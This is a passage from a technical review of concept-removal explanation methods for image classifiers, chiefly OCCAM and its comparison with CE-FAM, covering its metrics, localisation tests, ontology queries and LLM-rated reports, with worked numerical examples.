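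The left lane poses a different problem for such methods, because the bias depends on where a vehicle is. Suppose removing a car from the left lane lowers the "cannot turn right" score by 0.40 on average, and removing a car from elsewhere lowers it by 0.10. If the pictures contain equal numbers of both and all the results are recorded under "car", the average is 0.25. The user learns that the classifier relies on cars, which is reasonable for this task, and misses the planted bias. To reveal it, the method would have to use names such as "car in the left lane" or record the position of each mask. Nobody in these experiments tested naming and removal on the biased classifier, so it is unknown whether the approach would find the bias.

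Methods that start from counterfactual images can also miss things. Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge that ACE cannot assess the importance of an object's position, because its generator limits the search. They chose OCTET for the driving scenes because it can. An analyst who had used ACE there might have missed the left lane because of the generator's limits rather than any failure of the language model.

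An outsider's choice of method may depend on how much access they have to the classifier. Zablocki and colleagues cite a black-box method for producing counterfactual images, and GIFT's stages are interchangeable, so a user could try it, but their own experiments use OCTET and ACE. Russo and colleagues can name the visible contents of a picture with only black-box access, because this step requires nothing from the classifier.

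## Removing one named concept at a time with OCCAM, 2026

OCCAM removes each named thing it can outline, whether or not anyone suspects the classifier uses it. Russo and colleagues built it from three ready-made models that name, outline and paint out the things in a picture.

### From a picture to contribution scores

Let f_c(x) be the score that the classifier gives to class c for the picture x. OCCAM first runs the classifier on the unedited picture and records the predicted class ŷ, the one with the highest score. Four operations follow:

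Φ(x) = {k₁, …, k_N}

mᵢ = Ψ(x, kᵢ)

x̃ᵢ = R(x, mᵢ)

s(x, kᵢ) = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x̃ᵢ)

Φ is a language model that takes a picture and returns a list of concepts. The concepts are open-set, so their names and number N can vary between pictures. Ψ is a segmentation model that turns each name into a mask, and OCCAM discards any name without a valid mask. R is an inpainting model that fills the masked area. The last line gives the contribution score. Each removal starts from the original picture, so each edited copy is meant to lack only one concept.

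Russo and colleagues describe these scores as estimates of how necessary a concept is. To find out whether it is strictly necessary, the user has to check whether another class scores higher than ŷ on the edited picture.

The formula also covers only the predicted class, so when the classifier is wrong, the contribution scores show which concepts supported the wrong answer but not which counted against the right one.

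### What the three models can get wrong

Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, proposes the concepts, and no later step can add one that it omits. It receives no information about the classifier, so it lists what a language model tends to mention when describing a picture. It will rarely omit a tram, but it may omit a watermark or a strip of colour at the edge of the frame, even if the classifier depends on it. Listing something that is not in the picture does less harm, as long as the segmentation model finds nothing to outline.

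The list can also contain several names for one thing. In Russo and colleagues' introductory macaw example, the concepts with very large average drops include "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage". The masks for "parrot" and "macaw" should be almost identical. Even the "plumage" mask covers most of the bird, so a large drop for "plumage" does not show that the classifier relies on the bird's feathers rather than its shape.

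OCCAM draws its masks with SAM 3, a successor to the Segment Anything Model that Sun and colleagues used. Unlike the original model's outlines, SAM 3's come with names, because the model is designed to take a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outline every matching object (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). In the invented photograph of two trams, removing either tram alone leaves the prediction unchanged. OCCAM uses one mask per concept, so removing "tram" should take out both trams and reveal their joint effect, but the user cannot then tell how much each one contributed.

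Many noun phrases are ambiguous. Carion and colleagues mention "mouse", which can be an animal or a device, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. If the mask for a mirror leaves out the frame, the classifier may still recognise the mirror, and the contribution score will be too low. Some phrases, such as "brand identity", have no clear outline at all. When OCCAM drops such a concept from the results, the concept may still have contributed to the classification.

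Carion and colleagues built a benchmark for this task and score models on it by multiplying two measures. The first rates how well a model judges whether the concept is in the picture, on a scale from −1 to 1. SAM 3 scores 0.82 and people score 0.94. The second rates the outlines in pictures that contain the concept, and SAM 3 scores 65.9 out of 100 and people 77.0. The combined score is about 54 for SAM 3 and 73 for people, while the best earlier system reached 24.6. SAM 3 is a large improvement, but OCCAM's masks will still contain errors. If SAM 3 outlines a bench when asked for a suitcase, OCCAM removes the bench and records the drop under "suitcase".

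A user of OCCAM could catch some of these errors by adding a check before the inpainting step. Carion and colleagues used separately trained models for a similar check, judging whether the concept was present and rejecting bad masks, and the combined score rose from 54.0 to 62.3.

Two other limits of SAM 3 affect what OCCAM can investigate. Carion and colleagues trained it not to respond to subjective descriptions of people, such as "a smart person", so these concepts will probably receive no mask. SAM 3 also does much worse on specialised material. Its average precision on 100 specialised datasets was 15.2 out of 100, and rose to 36.5 only after training on a few examples from each. Anyone explaining a classifier for X-rays or factory parts should expect many missing masks.

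OCCAM removes concepts with LaMa, a 2021 inpainting model designed for large gaps. Traces of the removed object make the contribution score too low, and an unnatural fill can make it too high. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compares four inpainting models on pictures for a seal detector. LaMa often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills, and Stable Diffusion looked the most reliable. LaMa's fills therefore need checking, although the comparison relied on visual inspection of one kind of picture and does not settle which model is better for everyday photographs.

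### Percentages and log-odds

To compare OCCAM with other methods, Russo and colleagues convert the score changes into percentages. Let p be the class score for the original picture and pᵢ the score after removing concept i. The confidence drop percentage is

CDPᵢ = 100 · max(0, p − pᵢ) / (p + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average drop percentage (ADP) is the mean of CDPᵢ over all the concepts removed from a picture, and the maximum drop percentage (MDP) is the largest of them. A third measure uses the change in log-odds:

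LDᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) − ln(p/(1 − p))

MAD, the maximum absolute logit drop, is the largest absolute value of LDᵢ in the picture.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a macaw a score of 0.80, and OCCAM removes the eye, the beak and the whole bird in turn.

| Edit | "Macaw" score | Contribution score | CDP | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – | – | – |
| Remove the eye | 0.84 | −0.04 | 0% | +0.27 |
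| Remove the beak | 0.72 | 0.08 | 10% | −0.44 |
| Remove the bird | 0.02 | 0.78 | 97.5% | −5.28 |

The ADP is (0 + 10 + 97.5) / 3 = 35.8%, the MDP is 97.5% and the MAD is 5.28.

Removing the eye raised the score, but the percentage counts this as zero because the formula replaces every negative drop with 0. The contribution score keeps the sign, so only the evaluation loses this information. The clipping also makes noise look like influence. For example, removing a background object that the classifier ignores might shift the score by 0.04 up or down at random because of small flaws in the fill. The contribution scores would average zero over many pictures, but the drop percentages would be 5% half the time and 0% the other half, averaging 2.5%.

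The bird accounts for 97.5 of the 107.5 percentage points summed for the mean. Without it, the ADP would be 5%. If the language model had listed "parrot" and "macaw" as well as "bird", and all three had the same mask, the ADP for the same classifier and photograph would be (0 + 10 + 3 × 97.5) / 5 = 60.5%.

A longer list can also have the opposite effect. If a method names the bird and nine background objects that make no difference, the ADP is about 10%, whereas a method that names only the bird gets 97.5%. The longer list scores lower even though it is more informative, since it shows that the classifier ignores the background. MDP and MAD cannot fall when a method adds names, so a method that names more concepts has more chances of a high value.

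MAD ignores the direction of the change. If removing a distracting cage raised the score from 0.80 to 0.99, the log-odds would change by 3.21. A fall from 0.80 to 0.20 would change them by only 2.77, even though it would probably reverse the prediction.

### The comparison with CE-FAM

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM's drops with those of *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025), a method that also links named concepts to regions and contributions but needs access to the classifier's internals. CE-FAM attaches a small network to the classifier. This network learns to turn the average activations from several layers (3,840 numbers for ResNet50) into the vector that CLIP would produce for the same picture. As in the tests by Teneggi and Sulam, a dot product with CLIP's vector for "beak" then measures how strongly the classifier's activations indicate a beak.

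To find the concept's region, CE-FAM adapts Grad-CAM, a widely used method that sums a network's activation maps, weighting each by the gradient of the class score. CE-FAM uses the gradient of the concept's score instead. To measure the concept's contribution, it replaces the activation channels most important to the concept with an average value, one after another, and records how far the class score falls, without changing the image itself.

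Kuroki and Yamasaki show a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue songbird, that ResNet50 labelled "goldfinch". CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to the "indigo bunting" score, and masking the yellow regions corrected the prediction. OCCAM would measure the effect on "goldfinch", the predicted class, and could find that yellow patches support it. To learn that the patches also lower the "indigo bunting" score, the user would need that score for the same edited pictures. A classifier that returns all its scores would provide it without further queries.

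To compare the methods, Russo and colleagues removed the regions each one had found in the pictures and measured the change in the class score. They used this measure for CE-FAM too, in place of its own measure of contribution. The pictures came from Broden, a collection that includes masks for objects, parts, colours and materials. The team left out masks covering 99% or more of a picture.

OCCAM produced valid concepts for 99.6% of the pictures and CE-FAM for 82.0%. A concept counts as valid if it has a usable mask, whether or not it is correct. The drops were measured on 15,380 pictures per classifier, or 81% of the 18,901 in the validation set, so the pictures for which CE-FAM had no valid result do not worsen its averages.

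| Classifier | ADP: OCCAM | ADP: CE-FAM | MDP: OCCAM | MDP: CE-FAM | MAD: OCCAM | MAD: CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 47.19 | 44.18 | 93.89 | 84.14 | 4.57 | 3.37 |
| ResNet18 | 51.82 | 49.12 | 95.93 | 87.78 | 6.56 | 4.80 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.66 | 46.20 | 96.24 | 87.04 | 6.76 | 5.08 |

OCCAM leads on every measure for all three classifiers, by about 3 points in ADP and 8 to 10 in MDP. For ResNet50, its most damaging removal left an average of 6% of the class score, compared with 16% for CE-FAM's. Such consistent gaps over so many pictures are unlikely to be due to chance. Russo and colleagues conclude that OCCAM gives stronger and more reliable estimates of what each concept contributes, but the figures support only the claim that the estimates are stronger.

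Kuroki and Yamasaki point out that nobody knows a concept's true contribution to a classifier's prediction, so they assessed contributions only on examples. The Broden comparison avoids the need for true values by treating a larger drop as a better result, which would be reasonable if both methods had removed the same concepts. But OCCAM chooses its concept names freely, and the two methods may differ in how many concepts they remove per picture and how many of those are whole objects. The macaw calculation shows that such differences alone can move the ADP by far more than 3 points.

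The choice of pictures also makes the results harder to interpret. All three classifiers learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but Broden combines photographs from other collections, and its most common object labels are wall, sky, floor and tree. A classifier shown an empty living room still has to choose one of its 1,000 classes, and its score for that class may be low. The percentages don't show this, because a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 counts the same as a fall from 0.80 to 0.40.

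### The class object and the size of the mask

A classifier's score for "macaw" has to fall when the macaw disappears from the image, unless the classifier recognises macaws entirely by their surroundings. OCCAM's high MDP therefore shows mainly that Gemma named the class object, SAM 3 outlined it fully and LaMa erased it. A method has to do all three to measure anything else properly, but success at them is little evidence that OCCAM finds the dependencies a user would want to know about, such as a tram classifier's reliance on rails.

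The regions from CE-FAM may do worse because they are less complete. Thresholding a heatmap can leave a wing or a tail visible, which may be enough for the classifier to recognise the object. The gap in MDP would then reflect the quality of the outline rather than a better choice of concept.

Averages over context objects alone would be more informative. Russo and colleagues could exclude concepts that name the class object or one of its parts, then compare the methods on the rest. This would leave no concepts in the macaw example, but it would keep the rails, the overhead wire and the traffic light in the tram photograph.

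Large masks are a further problem. Removing a wall replaces more of the original image with inpainted content than removing a cup does, so the classifier's output depends more on what the inpainter generates. Shetty and colleagues removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because their inpainter failed on larger gaps. LaMa is designed to handle large gaps better, but the 99% limit on mask size still allows masks that leave almost nothing of the original photograph.

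Russo and colleagues define mask area as the percentage of pixels that a mask covers. In their main text, however, they report no comparison between masks of equal size on Broden, and no comparison with removing random regions. They do correct for mask size in a separate experiment with CLIP and SigLIP.

Suppose the bird in the invented photograph covers 30% of the picture and the beak 2%. As a control, the user separately removes a patch of foliage the size of the bird, which lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.60, and a patch the size of the beak, which lowers it from 0.80 to 0.79. These drops are 25% and 1.25%. Subtracting them from the drops for the bird and the beak leaves 72.5 percentage points for the bird and 8.75 for the beak. The bird still ranks above the beak, but the subtraction removes about a quarter of its apparent effect. For a wall or a stretch of sky, it might remove almost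 all of the effect.

The CE-FAM results give some reason to suspect that the size or position of the removed region affects the drop in class score. Kuroki and Yamasaki also tested how well CE-FAM's regions match Broden's masks, counting a hit when the match was more than halfway from random to perfect. For ResNet50, the highest-ranked region was a hit in only 14.9% of cases, averaged over the four types of concept, and in 29.9% for objects. Yet in the comparison by Russo and colleagues, removing CE-FAM's regions lowered the class score by 44% on average. If the regions were of similar quality in both experiments, many of these drops came from removing areas that do not match the intended concept. Some of those areas may still have mattered to the classifier, because CE-FAM derives them from the classifier's activations. But a method can evidently get a high ADP even when many of its regions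 do not match the concepts they are named after.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) removes concepts from CLIP's internal representation and counts how many of 5,000 predictions change. Removing the ten most influential concepts changed 16.9% of them, while removing ten random concepts changed 1.4%. This random control shows that removing just any ten concepts would not have had the same effect. A similar control for concepts removed from a photograph would also need random regions that match the concepts in size.

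### Can a low FID rule out artefacts?

Since any inpainted area can disturb a classifier, Russo and colleagues checked their edited pictures with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This measure compares two sets of pictures. An Inception network turns every picture into a list of features, and a program calculates the mean and the spread of the features in each set. For a single feature with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the distance is

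FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

The full version applies the same idea to all the features at once and includes the correlations between them. Two identical sets of pictures have a distance of 0. Researchers mostly use it to judge whether a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones.

The distance between original and edited pictures was 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlines of the class objects. Russo and colleagues consider both negligible and conclude that the drops come from removing the concepts, not from a loss of image quality.

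A low FID does not show that every individual edit worked. Suppose a single feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across 1,000 original pictures. If ten of the edits go badly wrong and shift the feature by 3, the edited set has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of about 1.04. The FID is then roughly 0.003, even though ten contribution scores may be worthless. A user who wants to know why one photograph lost its "tram" label cannot tell from the FID whether that photograph is one of the ten.

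A low FID is also to be expected here, since each edited picture is a copy of an original with part of it repainted. Yet the classifiers' class scores fell by about half on average on Broden after the edits. If the FID is barely affected by changes that cause such drops, it could also miss artefacts that cause them.

Shetty and colleagues used a more direct check, mirrored masks, to test the effect of inpainting alone. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects to compare how people and models describe scenes, treats the inpainter as a possible confounder. The fill depends on what the inpainter learned in training, and a generative editor may also alter things outside the mask, perhaps more so for large objects. The study therefore repeated the full experiment with MAT, a different type of inpainter, and the main gap between people and models remained.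 OCCAM's users could do the same with Stable Diffusion, using one more query per concept, and distrust any contribution score that changes a lot.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, subtract scores much as OCCAM does, but use raw outputs instead of probabilities. They first discard any pair of pictures in which the removal failed, changed the rest of the scene substantially or left conspicuous artefacts. Their main experiments use Waterbirds and UrbanCars, whose pictures are composites, so they can replace the background or remove an added object without an inpainter and without changing the bird or car. Such composites would also be a good test for OCCAM. If LaMa removes the added object and the score differs from that of the version composed without it, the difference must come from the mask or the fill.

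### Does OCCAM find the right place?

The other quantitative test checks whether OCCAM's masks match human-drawn outlines in the 12,419 validation pictures of ImageNet-S, each of which has a single outline of its class object. It compares OCCAM with CE-FAM and two older methods, CLIP-Dissect and WWW. The older two use CLIP to assign concepts to individual channels in the classifier's layers, so they too need the classifier's activations.

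Russo and colleagues adopted three measures from the evaluation of CE-FAM. The energy-based pointing game (EPG) is the share of a heatmap's total value that lies inside the outline. Normalized region accuracy (NRA) takes the top 1% of the heatmap's pixels, then the top 2% and so on, and calculates the overlap with the outline (the IoU) each time. The area under the resulting curve, AUC, goes into the formula

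NRA = (AUC − AUC_low) / (AUC_high − AUC_low)

where AUC_low is the area for a random region and AUC_high the area for a perfect one. If a heatmap reaches 0.15, a random region 0.06 and a perfect region 0.22, the NRA is 0.09/0.16 ≈ 0.56. Kuroki and Yamasaki introduced this correction because large objects give high areas even to random regions. The hit rate is the share of cases with an NRA above 0.5.

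| Classifier | Method | EPG | NRA | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CE-FAM | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| ResNet50 | OCCAM | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| ResNet18 | CE-FAM | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| ResNet18 | OCCAM | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | CE-FAM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| ViT-B/16 | OCCAM | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

OCCAM is ahead on all three measures for ResNet18 and behind on all three for ViT-B/16. For ResNet50 it has the best EPG but the lowest NRA of the four methods, below CLIP-Dissect (0.59) and WWW (0.60). Russo and colleagues' claim that OCCAM matches or surpasses earlier methods across architectures is too generous for ViT-B/16, where its hit rate is 12 points below CE-FAM's. The result is still respectable for a method that needs neither the classifier's activations nor a fixed vocabulary.

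OCCAM's scores barely change from one classifier to another, and for the two ResNets they are identical to two decimal places. This is because Gemma and SAM 3 produce the same masks whichever classifier the user wants to explain. CE-FAM's regions depend on the classifier and get worse when the classifier's activations are less informative. OCCAM's lead on ResNet18 therefore comes from CE-FAM's decline, and OCCAM's score mostly measures how well Gemma and SAM 3 perform.

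The only part of OCCAM's heatmaps that depends on the classifier comes from Grad-CAM. The evaluation protocol is designed for graded heatmaps, so Russo and colleagues adjusted each mask with the picture's Grad-CAM map. They stress, correctly, that they used Grad-CAM only for this evaluation and that OCCAM runs without it. But Grad-CAM needs the classifier's gradients and activations, so the published localisation scores do not describe the black-box output alone. Someone with only black-box access would get the plain masks, which could score higher or lower.

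The test also uses the true label to select the concept. Gemma proposes names for a picture, and a program picks the one closest in meaning to the label, as measured by a language model's sentence vectors. For a photograph labelled "macaw", it would choose "macaw" or "parrot" over "branch" or "sky". The evaluation leaves out any picture for which this matching fails, while CE-FAM's hit rate covers all samples, so the two hit rates may have different denominators.

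The result thus shows how well OCCAM outlines the class object once someone has picked the right name. It does not cover context objects or most parts, because ImageNet-S does not outline them. Broden outlines both, but Russo and colleagues excluded it from this test because freely chosen names are hard to match with its many overlapping labels. Parts are likely to be harder to outline than objects. On Broden, with ResNet50 and the best of four candidate regions, CE-FAM had a hit rate of 43.6% for objects and 18.5% for parts. A user would have to look at OCCAM's masks to check how often the one for "beak" covers the beak, or the one for "rails" covers the rails.

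## Turning many removals into an ontology

OCCAM produces a contribution score for every concept in every photograph. With ten concepts per photograph, a thousand photographs give 10,000 scores, too many to read one at a time. Russo and colleagues store the scores in an ontology, retrieve averages from it with queries, and have a language model write a report on a class.

### Classes, images, concepts and evidence

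The ontology is a graph whose entities are classes, images, concepts and pieces of evidence. Its relations connect each image to its predicted class, each concept to the images in which Gemma named it, and each piece of evidence to one image and one concept. Each piece of evidence includes its contribution score, mask and edited picture.

The evidence needs its own entity in the ontology because each contribution score describes a concept in a particular photograph. For example, removing the rails may lower the "tram" score by 0.60 in one photograph and by 0.10 in another.

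OCCAM's graph uses two web standards. The Resource Description Framework (RDF) represents information as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The Web Ontology Language (OWL) adds rules, for instance that nothing can be both an image and a concept.

A small graph for the invented tram archive shows how this works. The first photograph is the one from the earlier table, the second shows another tram, and the third shows a bus on a street with tram rails. The relation names are also invented, and the notation leaves out the web addresses that a real file needs.

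```
img1  predictedAs class_tram ;  hasConcept tram, rails .
img2  predictedAs class_tram ;  hasConcept streetcar, rails .
img3  predictedAs class_bus ;   hasConcept rails .

ev1   ofImage img1 ;  ofConcept tram ;       drop 0.86 .
ev2   ofImage img1 ;  ofConcept rails ;      drop 0.60 .
ev3   ofImage img2 ;  ofConcept streetcar ;  drop 0.78 .
ev4   ofImage img2 ;  ofConcept rails ;      drop 0.10 .
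ev5   ofImage img3 ;  ofConcept rails ;      drop 0.02 .
```

A semicolon means the next triple has the same subject, and a comma means it has the same subject and relation. The first line holds three triples, and the whole graph has 23.

### Running a query by hand

SPARQL is the standard query language for RDF. A query is a pattern with gaps, marked by question marks, and the software finds every way of filling the gaps from the stored triples. This one averages the drop per concept for the class "tram":

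```
SELECT ?concept (COUNT(DISTINCT ?img) AS ?images) (AVG(?drop) AS ?average)
WHERE {
  ?img predictedAs class_tram .
  ?ev  ofImage ?img ;  ofConcept ?concept ;  drop ?drop .
}
GROUP BY ?concept
```

The first line of the pattern matches img1 and img2. The second line then matches ev1 to ev4 but not ev5, because the classifier labelled img3 "bus". Grouping the four drops by concept gives the answer:

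| Concept | Images | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| tram | 1 | 0.86 |
| streetcar | 1 | 0.78 |
| rails | 2 | (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35 |

No triple in the graph states that the class "tram" depends on rails. The 0.35 exists only as a query result, and it would rise to 0.40 if the archivist added a third tram photograph in which removing the rails caused a drop of 0.50. Russo and colleagues designed OCCAM this way so that dependencies come from the measurements and nobody has to write them into the graph.

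The answer resembles the matrix of affected and removed categories that Shetty and colleagues built, but the graph also keeps the individual measurements behind each average. A user who doubts the 0.35 can list the photographs, see that the two drops are far apart, and open the edited picture for the larger one. Users can also run queries that nobody had planned when the data was stored, such as how the averages change without large masks.

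### What the consistency check covers

Russo and colleagues also run HermiT on the graph. HermiT is a reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions from an ontology's facts and rules. *GLaMoR* (2025) lists four tasks for reasoners, including checking whether one concept falls under another and whether an individual belongs to a concept. All four reduce to checking whether the ontology's statements can all be true at once.

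To check whether the ontology is consistent, the reasoner starts from the stored facts and applies the rules step by step, trying to build a model, a possible world in which all the statements hold. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the ontology is inconsistent. *Optimizing SPARQL Query Answering over OWL Ontologies* (2014) explains how the other questions reduce to checking consistency. To test whether a statement follows from the ontology, the reasoner adds the statement's opposite and checks whether a model still exists.

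Suppose a faulty script adds the triple "ev6 ofImage rails" to the tram graph. Under one rule, whatever follows "ofImage" is an image, so HermiT infers that rails are an image. The graph already lists rails as a concept. If another rule forbids anything from being both, HermiT reports an inconsistency. Without that rule, it classifies rails as both and reports no error.

In OCCAM, the check confirms, for example, that evidence connects only to images and concepts. Russo and colleagues expect it to be most valuable when someone merges graphs from several classifiers and datasets. But a merged graph of freely chosen names could grow very large, which could make it hard to check. *Hypertableau Reasoning for Description Logics* (2014), which presents HermiT, reports that the prototype could not process SNOMED CT, a medical ontology, because the ontology has so many concepts. Later versions may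 handle large ontologies better.

Many errors pass the check. If someone mistypes 0.60 as 0.06, the graph is still consistent. A removal with no photograph also passes, because OWL treats missing information as unknown, not as false. A SPARQL query for missing information would find this gap.

The reasoner contributes little to OCCAM's results so far, and Russo and colleagues state that their analyses mainly use the stored evidence. The averages come from queries, and a spreadsheet with one row per removal would give the same numbers. The formal rules would be more useful if the graph also included the facts that every macaw is a parrot and every parrot is a bird. HermiT could then infer that a drop recorded under "macaw" also concerns a bird.

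### Two readings of the macaw results

Russo and colleagues illustrate the last step with their macaw example. The query returns the number of images and the average drop for each concept, and a language model turns the results into prose. The results include the five names with very large drops ("parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage"), as well as "beak" and "eye", whose average drops are very low. According to this text, the classifier relies most on "high-level category cues" and not primarily on the geometry of the beak and eye.

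A simpler reading is that the first five names cover all or most of the bird and the other two cover small parts of it. The measurements cannot support the language model's reading over this one, because the classifier never receives the names, and how general a name is can affect the result only through the mask. If "avian" and "macaw" have the same mask, LaMa fills the same hole, the classifier scores the same edited picture, and the two drops are equal. "Plumage" also fits the simpler reading better, because it is a visible feature of the bird, like the beak but much larger, rather than a category.

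A user could check this by querying the average mask area for each concept alongside its average drop, since OCCAM records the area of each mask. If the masks for the five names with large drops each cover about a third of the picture and the beak's covers 2%, the ranking mostly reflects how much of the bird each edit removed. Comparing the masks directly would show whether the first four names refer to the same pixels. The correction for mask size discussed with OCCAM's other results would also help.

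The claim about the beak and eye is partly right, since their low averages suggest that the classifier can usually do without either one. But a classifier may use the beak and still recognise a macaw without it, if the colours are enough. To find out whether it uses the beak, the user would need a different test, such as keeping the beak and hiding the colours.

The language model also had the class name, "macaw". Its remark that people might consider the beak and eye diagnostic comes from general knowledge about birds, not from any removal. Readers of the report have to separate such remarks from the measurements.

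### Names, parts and averages

Freely chosen names split the evidence for one concept between synonyms. In the small tram graph, "tram" and "streetcar" have one photograph each, and merging them would give an average drop of 0.82 over two photographs. If Gemma tends to write "streetcar" for old vehicles and "tram" for modern ones, the two averages may differ because the classifier recognises one type of vehicle less reliably, and a reader might mistake this for a difference between two concepts.

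The sentence vectors that Russo and colleagues already use to match Gemma's names to dataset labels could also group synonyms automatically, but they might merge "rail" with "railing". Comparing masks within each photograph would be safer, since two names whose masks repeatedly cover the same pixels can share an entry whatever the words mean.

The opposite problem arises when one name has two meanings. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its method linked the class "drake", a male duck, to concepts such as "Rihanna" and "lyric", because its text encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician. In OCCAM, an entry for "crane" could combine drops from both birds and building sites. Querying a single class avoids most of this confusion, since pictures classified as "heron" rarely show construction machinery. An average over all classes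 can still mix the two meanings.

Parts and wholes cannot be merged the way synonyms can. The drop for "tram" includes whatever the windows, the headlights and the number on the front contribute, so adding the drops for the tram and its windows counts the windows twice. The relations that Russo and colleagues list connect concepts to images and evidence, not to one another. Adding a "part of" relation would let a user compare windows with headlights and leave out the whole tram. The masks could supply this relation. If nearly all of the beak's pixels lie inside the bird's mask in most pictures, the beak is probably part of the bird.

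Each average can also be skewed because it covers only the pictures in which Gemma named the concept. Suppose overhead wires are visible in 400 tram photographs, but Gemma mentions them in only the 40 where they are most prominent. If removing them lowers the classifier's score by an average of 0.30 in those 40 and would lower it by 0.05 in the other 360, the query returns 0.30. The average over all 400 would be (40 × 0.30 + 360 × 0.05) / 400 = 0.075, a quarter of that. Checking every picture for a fixed list of concepts would reduce this error, but OCCAM would then lose the advantage of letting Gemma name concepts freely.

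The query also selects pictures by their predicted class. If the classifier labels a tram on snow-covered rails "bus", the photograph counts towards the average for "bus", and the average for "tram" leaves this mistake out.

Any ranking by average can be misleading when some concepts are rare. If removing a bench lowers the classifier's score by 0.40 in two photographs out of 500, the bench ranks above rails, whose removal lowers the score by 0.30 in all 500. The count in OCCAM's query helps a careful reader notice this, and requiring a minimum number of pictures would remove the worst cases.

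Even a concept that occurs regularly in a class may appear in only a few photographs. ImageNet-S has 12,419 validation photographs for 919 classes, or about 13.5 per class. If Gemma names a concept in a third of a class's photographs, the concept's average is based on four or five drops. For example, drops of 0.60, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.05 have a mean of 0.30, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.73, so the true average could be zero or very large. The published query returns counts and averages but no measure of spread, and the published passage of the macaw report doesn't mention uncertainty. The graph stores the individual drops, so a user can calculate the intervals and give them to the language model.

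### Do better ratings mean better explanations?

Russo and colleagues tested whether a language model writes better reports from an ontology than from the same results presented in other ways. For five randomly chosen ImageNet-S classes, they gave the model the results as a plain text summary, a flat JSON file, and an ontology it could query for averages. Four other language models and 30 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk then rated each report from 1 to 5 on how well a set of images supported it.

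| Judge | Plain text | JSON | Ontology | Gain from plain text to ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 4.60 | 4.20 | 4.80 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 4.80 | +0.80 |
| Qwen 235B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | +1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.60 | +0.20 |
| Crowd workers | 4.55 | 4.33 | 4.70 | +0.15 |
| Average of the five rows | 4.31 | 4.23 | 4.78 | +0.47 |

The ontology has the highest rating in every row. Russo and colleagues conclude that a formal ontology makes explanations more coherent and faithful, but that structure alone does not help, since JSON did no better than plain text.

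The language models' scores are probably based on very few ratings. They are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each model gave one whole-number rating to each of the five reports. If so, the four models together gave plain text 85 points out of 100, JSON 84 and the ontology 96. Qwen and Gemini account for nine of the eleven points between plain text and the ontology, and ChatGPT and Gemma for one each. The overall average also counts the 30 crowd workers as a single judge, and their ratings rose by only 0.15 from plain text to the ontology.

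Gemma 27B appears to name the concepts in OCCAM, so it is not a fully independent judge. However, its gain is one of the two smallest among the language models, so there is no sign of bias towards the ontology.

Ratings this close to the maximum of 5 leave little room to distinguish good reports from very good ones. The rating for plain text could have risen by at most 0.69. High ratings show that readers found the reports plausible and consistent with the pictures, but not that the reports describe the classifier correctly. A report that a classifier relies on plumage would seem plausible beside almost any set of macaw photographs, even if the classifier relies on the branches.

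The test would be more informative if it included deliberately false reports. Russo and colleagues could swap the drops of two concepts, or present a report on one classifier as a report on another, and see whether the ratings fall. If false reports also scored above 4, the ratings would mainly measure how convincing the text is. The raters in the DEXTER study by Carnemolla and colleagues at least knew which biases the classifiers had.

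The comparison also changes both the format of the records and how the language model accesses them. The model could query the ontology, but it received the text or JSON all at once. The higher ratings may therefore come entirely from the ability to query, not from OWL. Letting the model query the same records in an ordinary database would separate the two explanations.

### Trees that a language model writes and a network prunes

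Other researchers start from a hierarchy instead of separate measurements. *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (Yang and Wang, 2024) describes LVX, which builds a tree of attributes for each class. A language model first writes the tree from general knowledge, grouping its entries under concepts, substances, attributes and environments. The tree for "dog" might include a wet nose and floppy ears.

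LVX then fits the tree to a particular network. It collects 5 to 30 pictures for each attribute from a search engine or an image generator and passes them through the network to obtain their feature vectors. Each training photograph goes to the attribute whose pictures lie closest to it, according to

d(q, p) = −ln(1 + 1/‖q − p‖²)

where q is the vector of the photograph and p that of an attribute picture. The value becomes more negative as the vectors get closer, from −0.69 at a distance of 1 to −1.61 at 0.5. LVX removes the attributes that attract the fewest photographs and asks the language model for finer details of the most popular ones. After five rounds, the explanation for a new photograph consists of the branches that lead to its nearest attributes.

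Russo and colleagues criticise LVX for imposing its relations top-down. This criticism is only partly fair. The language model does set which attribute goes under which, but the network's features determine which branches are kept and extended.

Yang and Wang measured how much the pruning and growing helps, in one case by comparing LVX's trees with trees based on human annotations. The score is the number of nodes in the largest part the two trees share, divided by the geometric mean of the tree sizes and multiplied by 100, so two ten-node trees that share three nodes score 30. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the language model's first tree scored 28.1 and the refined tree scored 31.1. The gain is small, and most of the agreement was present before the network influenced the tree.

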